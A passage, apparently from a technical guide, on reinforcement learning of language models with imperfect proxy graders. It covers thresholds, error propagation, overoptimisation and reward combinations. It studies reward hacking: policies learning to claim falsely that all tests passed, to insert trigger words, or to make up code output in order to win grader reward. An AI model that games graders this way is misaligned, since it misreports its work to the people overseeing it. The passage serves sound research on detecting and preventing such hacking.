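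A proxy can be much less accurate on unfamiliar responses. The macro-F1 of Xie and colleagues' probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when they added responses from two other model families to the test. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that retraining an image-caption grader on verified outputs from the policy made it better at choosing captions but less accurate on a standard benchmark. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have rejected the more useful grader.

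Reinforcement learning can supply varied examples for training the proxy, since the policy changes as it trains. Su, Yu and colleagues (*Crossing the Reward Bridge*, March 2025) ran a training stage with a 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier and kept its verdicts on 160,000 responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on those verdicts and used it in new runs on different problems. The resulting policy scored 62.5% in mathematics, compared with 62.7% when the 72-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards and 58.8% when a 7-billion-parameter model not trained on the verdicts did. On college-level questions in many subjects, the policy scored 27.3% with the small trained verifier and 26.6% with the large one.

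These results support training a small grader on a large one's verdicts, but the conditions were favourable. Both graders had a reference answer to compare with each response, which makes grading easier. The large grader, a 72-billion-parameter model, also did the final scoring, so any errors the small grader had copied from it would not have counted against the policy.

### Setting a threshold

If training requires a yes-or-no verdict, the developer must choose a threshold. Tao and colleagues tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on 750 responses to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The table gives its error rates at four thresholds, with $J$ in percentage points. The last column applies those rates to a policy that is correct 20% of the time.

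| Threshold | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | $J$ | Share of accepted responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 | 33% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 50.7 | 39% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 49.9 | 44% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 44.3 | 46% |

A threshold of 3 gives the highest $J$, but its lead of 0.8 points over a threshold of 5 is well within the sampling error for 750 responses, so the choice should depend on which errors do more harm. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 rejects another 10.4% of correct responses and lowers the false-positive rate by 9.6 points. That is probably worthwhile if the policy could learn to produce the wrong responses that the proxy accepts, but less so if correct responses are so rare that the policy needs to learn from almost all of them.

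This reward model was not the best grader in the test at any threshold. A rule-based program that compares final answers accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones, for a $J$ of 68.4. Before training a proxy, it is worth checking whether a simple program can grade well enough.

A threshold that suits one version of a proxy may not suit the next. Across nine checkpoints of Li and colleagues' value network, the threshold with the highest $J$ ranged from 0.46 to 1.08. Between two successive checkpoints, the overall AUC rose from 0.923 to 0.930, yet at a fixed threshold of 0.52 the share of accepted responses that were correct fell from 80% to 54%. Li and colleagues set the final threshold using 512 responses from the policy they were about to train, choosing the value at which the network accepted as many responses as the verifier did. The network's verdicts matched the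 verifier's on 93.4% of that sample. The best threshold can also change during training, so the developer may have to refit it.

### A checklist before training

1. Sample fresh responses from the current policy, using the same temperature and length limit as the planned run, and have the verifier grade them. Eight responses to each of 64 prompts would cost about $68 at the Claude price in the earlier budget. Keep these prompts out of the proxy's training data.
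2. Check how many responses the proxy can read in full. In Shum and colleagues' tests, a limit of 32,000 tokens was long enough for only 12.5% of the agents' records, while 128,000 tokens was enough for 99.5%.
3. Compute the AUC within each prompt and compare it with a simple rule such as ranking shorter responses higher. Only prompts with both correct and wrong responses count. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, that was 46 prompts out of 128, so the sample may need to be larger.
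4. Compare the mean score with the pass rate in each bin. If they differ, fit a correction on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Set any threshold in the same way.
5. Look at the spread of scores within each group. If most responses score close to the maximum, the proxy will give the policy little to learn from, whatever its accuracy.
6. Check for a length bias separately among correct and wrong responses. Li and colleagues found that longer responses scored lower even when the problem and outcome were the same (a correlation of −0.43). A policy trained on the uncorrected score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps.
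7. Read the wrong responses with the highest scores and look for features they share, such as a confident claim that all tests passed. Add responses with those features to the test set, since the policy may learn to produce more of them.
8. If several proxies pass these checks, use the short trial run described earlier to choose between them.

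## How the proxy's errors reach the policy

A wrong grade changes the policy only through the advantage, so its effect depends on how it alters comparisons within a group. Random errors weaken the training signal but leave its average direction correct. If the errors depend on something the policy can learn to produce, they give the policy a second way to earn reward.

### Random errors shrink the signal

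Suppose the proxy's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Let $r$ be the verifier's grade (0 or 1) and $\hat r$ the proxy's. For a wrong response, the expected proxy grade is the false-positive rate (FPR). For a correct response, it is the true-positive rate, which equals the FPR plus $J$. One formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r] = \text{FPR} + J\,r.$$

The FPR term is the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves only $J$ times the true advantage:

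$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_i - \bar{\hat r}\big] = J\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Suppose two of eight patches are correct, and the proxy has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, which gives $J = 0.7$.

| | True grade | True advantage | Expected proxy grade | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct patch (2) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| Each wrong patch (6) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.175 |
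| Group mean | 0.25 | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |

Every expected advantage keeps its sign and shrinks to 70% of its true size. The advantages in single groups scatter around these expected values, and the proxy grades all eight patches correctly only 34% of the time ($0.8^2 \times 0.9^6$). Since the signal is multiplied by $J = 0.7$ and the scatter stays about the same, an equally reliable update needs roughly $1/J^2$ times as many responses, or about twice as many. A larger step size, or a correction based on known error rates, restores the size of the signal but also magnifies the scatter.

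GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and grading errors change that as well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large group the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the share of responses that the grader accepts. The table applies this formula to two graders with the same $J$ of 0.8. It gives the gap as a percentage of what a perfect grader would produce.

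| Share of responses that are correct | 20% false positives, no false negatives | No false positives, 20% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 25% | 71% | 87% |
| 2% | 27% | 89% |

Every entry would be 80% if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. The division makes false positives do much more damage than false negatives on hard prompts. When 2% of responses are correct, a perfect grader's rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.14, and dividing by this small number gives rare successes extra weight. The grader with 20% false positives accepts nearly 22% of responses, which raises the standard deviation to 0.41 and removes much of that extra weight. On very easy prompts, false negatives do more damage.

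### The sign of J

Rad and colleagues used the $J/\sigma$ gap to predict how training would go. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong response and $\eta$ is the step size, then in their simplest model, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because the model learns only from groups that contain both kinds of response. The other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's weights change. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$ rises or falls. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards 0 however noisy the grader is. If $J$ is zero, $p$ doesn't change on average. If $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1, so almost all responses become wrong.

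In January 2026, Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using groups of eight and no KL penalty, and flipped the test verdicts at random to reach a chosen $J$. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
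|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The paper's slogan, "rate, not fate", means that random noise delays learning without lowering final accuracy. The runs don't establish that, because they stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

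The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also conflict with the theory's prediction that, late in training, the remaining error falls faster when there are no false negatives. The false-positive grader, which has no false negatives, gave the worse result. The $J/\sigma$ gap between correct and wrong responses may explain this. For a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, with groups of eight, the gap averages about 0.75 with the false-negative grader and 0.60 with the false-positive one, compared with 2.25 for a perfect grader. These runs started near 13% and never got close to the late stage that the theory describes.

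A KL penalty changes the prediction, because training settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. A smaller $J$ weakens that push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training doesn't raise it.

### Errors that a whole group shares

The calculations so far assume that each response's error is independent of the others. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested the effect of dependent errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a separate study from Plesner's cost comparison. In April 2026 they trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and corrupted the test results in four ways. The reward was the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for badly formatted answers. The table gives the final reward on 90 validation problems, scored with uncorrupted test results. The model scored 0.487 before training.

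| Grading errors during training | Final reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 4 |
| 10% chance of flipping every result in the group | 0.883 | 6 |
| 10% chance of flipping one test's results across the group | 0.881 | 2 |
| 10% chance of flipping all of one response's results | 0.863 | 2 |
| 10% chance of flipping each single result | 0.852 | 2 |

All four methods flip a tenth of the results, but flipping them separately for each response lowers performance by two to three points, while flipping them for whole groups barely lowers it. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it and leaves the sizes unchanged. With flip probability $p$, the expected advantage is therefore $(1-2p)$ times the true one, and nine groups in ten have no errors. Flipping responses separately scrambles the order within many more groups.

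With whole-group flips, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at flip rates up to 20% and was 2 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

Real graders don't invert a tenth of all groups at random, but their errors do cluster by group. In September 2026, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for rule-based mathematics checkers on 24,998 groups of eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.530. For estimating the error rate, $n$ responses with correlation $\rho$ carry as much information as

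$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which is 1.70 for a group of eight. Even a group of 64 would count as only 1.86, so larger groups barely help to average out this kind of error.

The clustering depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Some of it may come from differences in difficulty, because errors concentrate on prompts with higher error rates even if the errors on each prompt are independent. Xin did not separate this effect from dependence between errors on the same prompt, and did no training.

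The effect on training depends on which responses share the error. If the checker rejects every correct answer in a group because all of them are fractions, all the grades are zero and the group is wasted, but it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. If half of the correct answers are decimals, which the checker accepts, the decimals get a higher advantage and the policy learns to avoid fractions. Avoiding fractions is harmless here, but a wrong response can also gain an advantage from its form.

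### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose the coding agent's reward head has only one flaw, which is that it accepts every attempt that ends with the claim that all tests passed, even when the patch doesn't work. The agent makes this claim in 1% of its attempts, and its patches are correct 60% of the time both with and without the claim.

This proxy is excellent by the usual measures. It accepts 1% of wrong patches and rejects no correct ones, so $J$ is 0.99. But the mean grade is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.604$, and an attempt with the claim always gets a grade of 1, so its advantage is 0.396. Under the real tests, attempts with the claim would have an average advantage of zero, since they are no better than the others. The next table shows how the proxy's grades change if the claim spreads while the agent's true success rate stays at 60%.

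| Attempts with the claim | False-positive rate | $J$ | Mean proxy grade | Advantage of an attempt with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.604 | 0.396 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The proxy is the same in every row, but its $J$ falls because the policy writes more of the responses that the proxy misjudges. A proxy that accepted a random 1% of wrong patches would also start with a $J$ of 0.99, but the policy could not learn to raise that 1%.

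How far the claim spreads depends on what else the policy can learn. A correct patch without the claim also has an advantage of 0.396, so training also raises accuracy. Suppose one weight controls how often the agent makes the claim and another controls how often its patch is correct. The average push on the first is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.4 \approx 0.004$, and on the second it is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.99 \approx 0.24$, sixty times as large, because the agent so rarely makes the claim. If fixing bugs were as easy to learn as adding a sentence, the agent would approach full accuracy first, and the claim would then add little reward. In practice, accuracy stalls on the hard bugs, while adding the claim gets a reward of 1 on all of them, so the agent makes it more and more often.

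In this example the claim doesn't lower accuracy, so at worst training stalls at 60%. Now suppose that attempts with the claim are correct only 10% of the time, perhaps because the agent makes the claim when it gives up early. $J$ starts at 0.98 and the claim's advantage is still 0.396, but true accuracy falls towards 10% as the agent makes the claim more often.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues produced both outcomes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add several decimal numbers, a task where the correct grade is always available, and built specific errors into the grader. With an error-free grader, both models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

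| Error built into the grader | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report first-attempt accuracies of 85.6% with the clean grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The difference comes from the behaviour that goes with each word. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with the word and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output instead of calculating step by step.

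The false negatives did less damage because the policy could avoid them and still solve the problem. When the grader rejected answers in English, nearly every correct answer failed at first. The Qwen model then began to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model began to add filler text that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the correct answers they tended to appear in, and accuracy again levelled off. Rare phrases with a negative one died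 out before they could do harm, in line with the sixty-to-one comparison above.

A grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the policy turned out. With the grader that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, keeping only those on one side of the true value, the grader made fewer errors at the start but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because the models learned from the one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate. The errors were artificial and limited to one kind of arithmetic problem, so these results don't show how often this happens.

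### Leaky tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, published in July, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in a test-based reward. The original tests for MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, average about three per problem, and many wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 400 steps with each set of tests as the reward, keeping everything else the same. Zhang did five runs with each set and registered the main comparison in advance.

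The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the extended tests. On 292 held-out problems scored with the extended tests, the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind those trained on the extended tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not grow either during training or in a follow-up twice as long. Results were similar for two other model families.

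These errors had little of what made "python" dangerous. Each weak test suite accepts particular wrong programs for its own problem, so no single habit is rewarded across problems. All 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest persistent source of errors were different from one another. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, which suggests that the tests rewarded existing mistakes rather than causing new ones. When wrong and correct programs in the same group both pass, they get the same grade, so the grade doesn't favor the wrong ones.

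Some updates pushed the policy in the wrong direction. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extended tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests and could confirm errors in only 48% of them. The rest included correct programs that failed because the extended tests were faulty.

The 0.20-point gap is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points with the better tests, so a loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of the gain. In an exploratory analysis of the 47 held-out problems with leaky tests, the models trained on the extended tests scored 1.6 points higher, though five problems accounted for most of that difference and it did not clearly appear in the other model families. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might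 also pick up a habit that these models did not.

Zhang could at least predict where the errors would occur. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the extended ones. This share correlated strongly with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). The graded sample from the earlier checklist allows the same comparison for a proxy.

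### When the policy leaves the proxy's training data

A test suite applies the same rule to every program, but a learned proxy estimates grades from examples. Its training labels constrain its scores only for responses similar to those examples. As the policy changes, its responses become less like them, and the proxy scores some too high and others too low. Training then makes the overrated responses more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the errors don't cancel out and the proxy becomes even less accurate.

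Several measurements fit this account. The share of wrong proofs that the Lean proxy accepted rose during training, as described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, when a policy was trained with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. They also cite a result from outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

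The classic study of this process is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxies on its preference labels, and then trained policies on the proxies' scores. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. This gap between the two scores is called *overoptimisation*, and it was worse when the proxy had been trained on little data.

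Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and examined what happens to the advantages. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise forum posts, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The proxy was the same kind of model with a reward head, and the gold standard was an 8-billion-parameter reward model. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is chance. The gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy's score kept rising.

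Over the same period, the proxy gave a growing share of responses an advantage with the wrong sign, so training made more bad responses more likely and more good ones less likely. A random grader with a positive $J$ gets the sign right on average throughout training. This proxy got worse during training, and its early average was a poor guide to the late updates.

Overoptimisation did not always occur. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response higher than a human-written one, before and after ordinary training on the proxy.

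| Task and policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% |

The larger model also had a larger proxy, so we can't tell from the table which of the two mattered. Ono and colleagues then gave less weight to any response whose advantage would change sign if the reward head's parameters changed slightly. This raised the Pythia model's final win rate from 21.0% to 60.0% and added almost no computing time. The KL penalty was still needed, because when it was very small the gold score collapsed with or without the reweighting. They also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer could do only with a budget for trusted grades.

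Theory now explains why the KL penalty matters so much. If training with penalty coefficient $\beta$ finds the best possible policy for a reward $r$, that policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, published in December, compare the best policy for the true reward with the best one for a proxy. Apart from normalisation, the two differ by a factor of $e^{(\hat r - r)/\beta}$ for each response. If the proxy overrates a response by 0.5, the factor is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 148 when it is 0.1, and about 22,000 when it is 0.05. Weakening the penalty therefore multiplies the weight on the proxy's worst overestimates, even if they are rare.

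Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that averaging the scores of $n$ proxies brings the policy closer to the best one at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, provided the proxies' errors average to zero. If the proxies share a mistake, as they may when developers fine-tune them from the same base model, averaging does not remove it. The theory describes ideal optimisation, and the policies that the researchers trained with GRPO and PPO fell well short of it. The researchers did not measure overoptimisation.

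### Why imperfect graders sometimes work

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye conclude that an imperfect verifier can be good enough, while other studies report that wrong grades make a policy collapse. In an October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of error. Their survey includes a run by Ang Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a grader that reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct grades. By contrast, Yulai Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on grades from a language-model judge that tended to accept any response with a phrase that sounded like the start of an argument. The policy collapsed, and 94% of its responses became the words "Thought Process:".

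The judge's weakness let the policy learn a phrase that worked on every question, whereas reversing the verdict on random questions gives it no phrase to learn. Other errors, such as those from Zhang's leaky tests, fall between these two cases because they persist but are hard to exploit. Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang tested another error of this kind by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

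The kind of error only partly explains the damage to the policy. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when just 30% of questions had reversed grades, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Omar El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Their runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which can turn a delay into a lasting loss. They also left out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

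Some of the reported robustness to grading errors may also not be real. Random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for true grades. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. The benchmark may have been in the Qwen model's original training data, since the model could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their opening parts. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model. A developer who tests a noisy grader on one such model with an old benchmark could therefore mistake the model's existing knowledge for tolerance of errors.

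Besides the random flips, Plesner and colleagues' noise study included two extra runs in which a language model predicted the test results. These runs are the study's closest comparison to a learned proxy. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but the smaller one accepted more wrong answers. Each judge was used in only one run, and Plesner and colleagues did not identify what, if anything, the policy had learned to exploit.

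## Putting both scores into one reward

If the proxy supplies the whole reward, the policy can profit from its errors. Verifier grades reduce that profit, but how far depends on how the trainer combines them with the proxy's scores. Developers use four main recipes:

- A *weighted sum* adds the two scores for each response.
- *Substitution* uses the verifier's grade where there is one and the proxy's score elsewhere.
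- A *gate* uses the verdict to set the range in which the reward falls, and the proxy's score to rank responses within that range.
- *Alternation* grades some updates entirely with the verifier and the others entirely with the proxy.

Weighted sums and gates are meant to add detail to pass-or-fail grades. They don't reduce the number of verifier calls, because they need a verdict on every response. Only substitution and alternation call the verifier less often.

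### Weighted sums and the break-even weight

Let $v$ be the verifier's grade and $p$ the proxy's score for the same response, both between 0 and 1. With a weight $w$ on the verifier, the reward is

$$R = w\,v + (1-w)\,p.$$

The combined reward $R$ has a bias of $R - v = (1-w)(p - v)$, where $v$ is the verifier's score, $p$ is the proxy score from the reward model, and $w$ is the weight on $v$. A weight of 0.8 therefore leaves a fifth of every proxy error in the reward.

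Now suppose the policy can learn an exploit, a habit that raises the proxy's average score by $g$ (the proxy gain) and lowers the verifier's average grade by $\ell$ (the true loss). The habit changes the average reward by $(1-w)g - w\ell$, which is positive whenever

$$w < \frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even weight*. Below it, the exploit still pays.

The earlier coding agent's reward head accepts any claim that all tests passed. The agent's attempts are correct 10% of the time with the claim and 60% without it. The claim raises the average proxy grade from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4, and lowers the average verifier grade from 0.6 to 0.1, a loss of 0.5. The break-even weight on the verifier is therefore 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

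| Weight on the verifier | Average reward, ordinary attempts | Average reward, attempts with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The break-even weight is higher for harder bugs. If ordinary attempts succeed only 20% of the time, the claim gains 0.8 and loses 0.1, so the weight has to exceed 0.89. If they succeed 90% of the time, a weight of 0.11 is enough. If the claim doesn't reduce accuracy, the break-even weight is 1, so no weighted sum removes the incentive completely.

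Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *G3PO* that any weight above 0.5 on the verifier ranks every correct response above every wrong one, provided the proxy's scores lie between 0 and 1. But the agent can still gain reward by making the claim on a bug it rarely fixes. Nearly all attempts at such a bug are wrong with or without the claim, so making the claim prevents few successes and raises the reward of all the failures.

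*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, describes a reward that added points for correctness to points for good conduct, such as grounding answers in evidence and keeping costs down. The model could earn the conduct points even with a wrong answer, and those points were often easier to get.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested weighted sums under controlled conditions in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers plus a bonus for negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so the bonus behaves like an error in a proxy reward that the model can exploit, although it is a fixed rule rather than a learned prediction of the verifier's grade. The table gives the share of held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

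| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on the bonus | 4.0% | 61.6% |

With the smaller model, every bonus weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended in almost 100% negative answers. A smaller bonus only delayed the collapse.

The break-even formula explains part of this. Before training, the smaller model solved at most 14% of problems in a single attempt, and probably far fewer, so it had little reward to lose by giving up on them. That success rate puts the break-even weight between about 0.88 and 0.97, so 0.9 may have been too low from the start. But the larger model began with an even lower success rate and did not collapse at 0.9. Perhaps it learned to solve problems before it discovered the bonus, and by then the bonus was smaller than the reward it would lose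 by giving up on them.

### Substitution

With substitution, the reward is $v$ for a verified response and $p$ for any other. If the trainer picks responses to verify at random with probability $q$, the average reward for a response is

$$q\,v + (1-q)\,p,$$

which is the weighted sum with $w = q$. The bias and the break-even point are therefore the same, but the developer can no longer choose the weight freely, because it equals the verification rate. At 15%, the rate that the earlier $2,000 budget allowed, an exploit pays unless its true loss is at least 5.7 times its proxy gain. At 5%, an exploit that turned every success into a failure would still pay if it raised the average proxy score by more than 0.053.

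Random selection matters here. In the Lean experiment described earlier, about 43% of proofs overall got a verdict from Lean, but the chance depended on how long a proof took to check. Quick proofs nearly always get a verdict, while slow ones get only the proxy's score, so their effective $q$ is close to zero. In principle, a policy could exploit this by writing wrong proofs that take a long time to check.

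Random selection also keeps a difference in scale from becoming a bias. If the proxy scores everything two points higher than the verifier, each verified response loses two points. Random checks make good and bad responses equally likely to lose these points, so the effect averages out, but it still adds a lot of noise.

Egashira and colleagues designed an experiment to study unreliable triggers, but it amounts to substitution. In further runs with the "python" trigger, the grader automatically accepted only some of the responses containing the word and graded the others correctly, as if a trainer had verified a random share.

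| Share of "python" responses graded correctly | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Collapse |
| 20% | Long delay, no complete collapse |
| 50% | Slight delay, no exploitation |

At 20%, the Qwen model at first followed the path of the collapsing run, then began to recover after about step 100.

These results fit the break-even formula if the break-even weight falls as the policy improves. Responses with "python" are almost never correct, so if ordinary responses succeed with probability $s$, the exploit gains $1-s$ under the reward model and loses $s$ under the verifier. The break-even weight is therefore $1-s$. Both models started near $s = 0.2$, where even 50% verification is too little. At 50% verification, the exploit stops increasing the reward once the model solves half of the problems, and at 20%, only once it solves 80% of them. The outcome depends on whether the policy learns the arithmetic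 or the trigger faster.

This was an easy case because the verifier was accurate and the flaw was artificial. Direct tests of substitution at verification rates of 5% and 20% went badly, as the next section describes.

### Gates

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) is the method that Tao and colleagues introduced in October 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It splits the responses to each prompt into those that the verifier accepted and those that it rejected. Within each set, it rescales the proxy's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $u$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

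$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejected the response,}\\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepted it.}\end{cases}$$

Rejected responses score between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. The best rejected response scores lower than the worst accepted one only if $\alpha < 1-\beta$, that is, if

$$\alpha + \beta < 1.$$

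The paper allows each parameter to be as large as 1, so a rejected response can score higher than an accepted one. For example, if both parameters are 0.6, a rejected response could score 0.6 and an accepted one 0.4. The paper's runs used 0.05 or 0.1 for both, which leaves a wide gap between the scores of rejected and accepted responses.

The bands solve the scale problem described earlier, in which a passing patch got an RLOO advantage of −5 because three failing patches had high proxy scores. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the failing patches get rewards of 0.05, 0 and −0.05 and the passing one gets 0.95, so its advantage is 0.95. The bands also limit the bias, because no reward differs from the verdict by more than 0.05.

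Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems, using a program that checks answers as the verifier and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM as the proxy. Here the verifier was the cheaper grader, and they combined the two scores to get more detailed grades rather than to save money.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
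| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

GPT-4o graded the hard-to-verify tests by comparing each answer with a reference. HERO's lead on these tests was much smaller when the training problems were also hard to verify. It scored 56.5, compared with 53.7 for the reward model and 54.2 for the verifier.

An ablation replaced the bands with a plain weighted sum. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests, sums with verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 scored 60.2, 61.4 and 60.4. These scores are essentially no better than the verifier alone, which scored 61.0, and well below HERO, which scored 73.2. But the comparison may overstate the value of the bands. AceMath's raw scores can differ by many points, and if the sums used them without rescaling, a ten-point difference would outweigh the verifier's verdict even at a verifier weight of 0.9. A weighted sum of properly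 scaled scores might have done better.

Pronesti and colleagues provide a comparison without this problem. Their proxy was a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of a solution, with scores between 0 and 1. Their gate, G3PO, ranks responses by verdict and then by proxy score, and replaces the rewards with evenly spaced advantages from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

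| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 36.4% |
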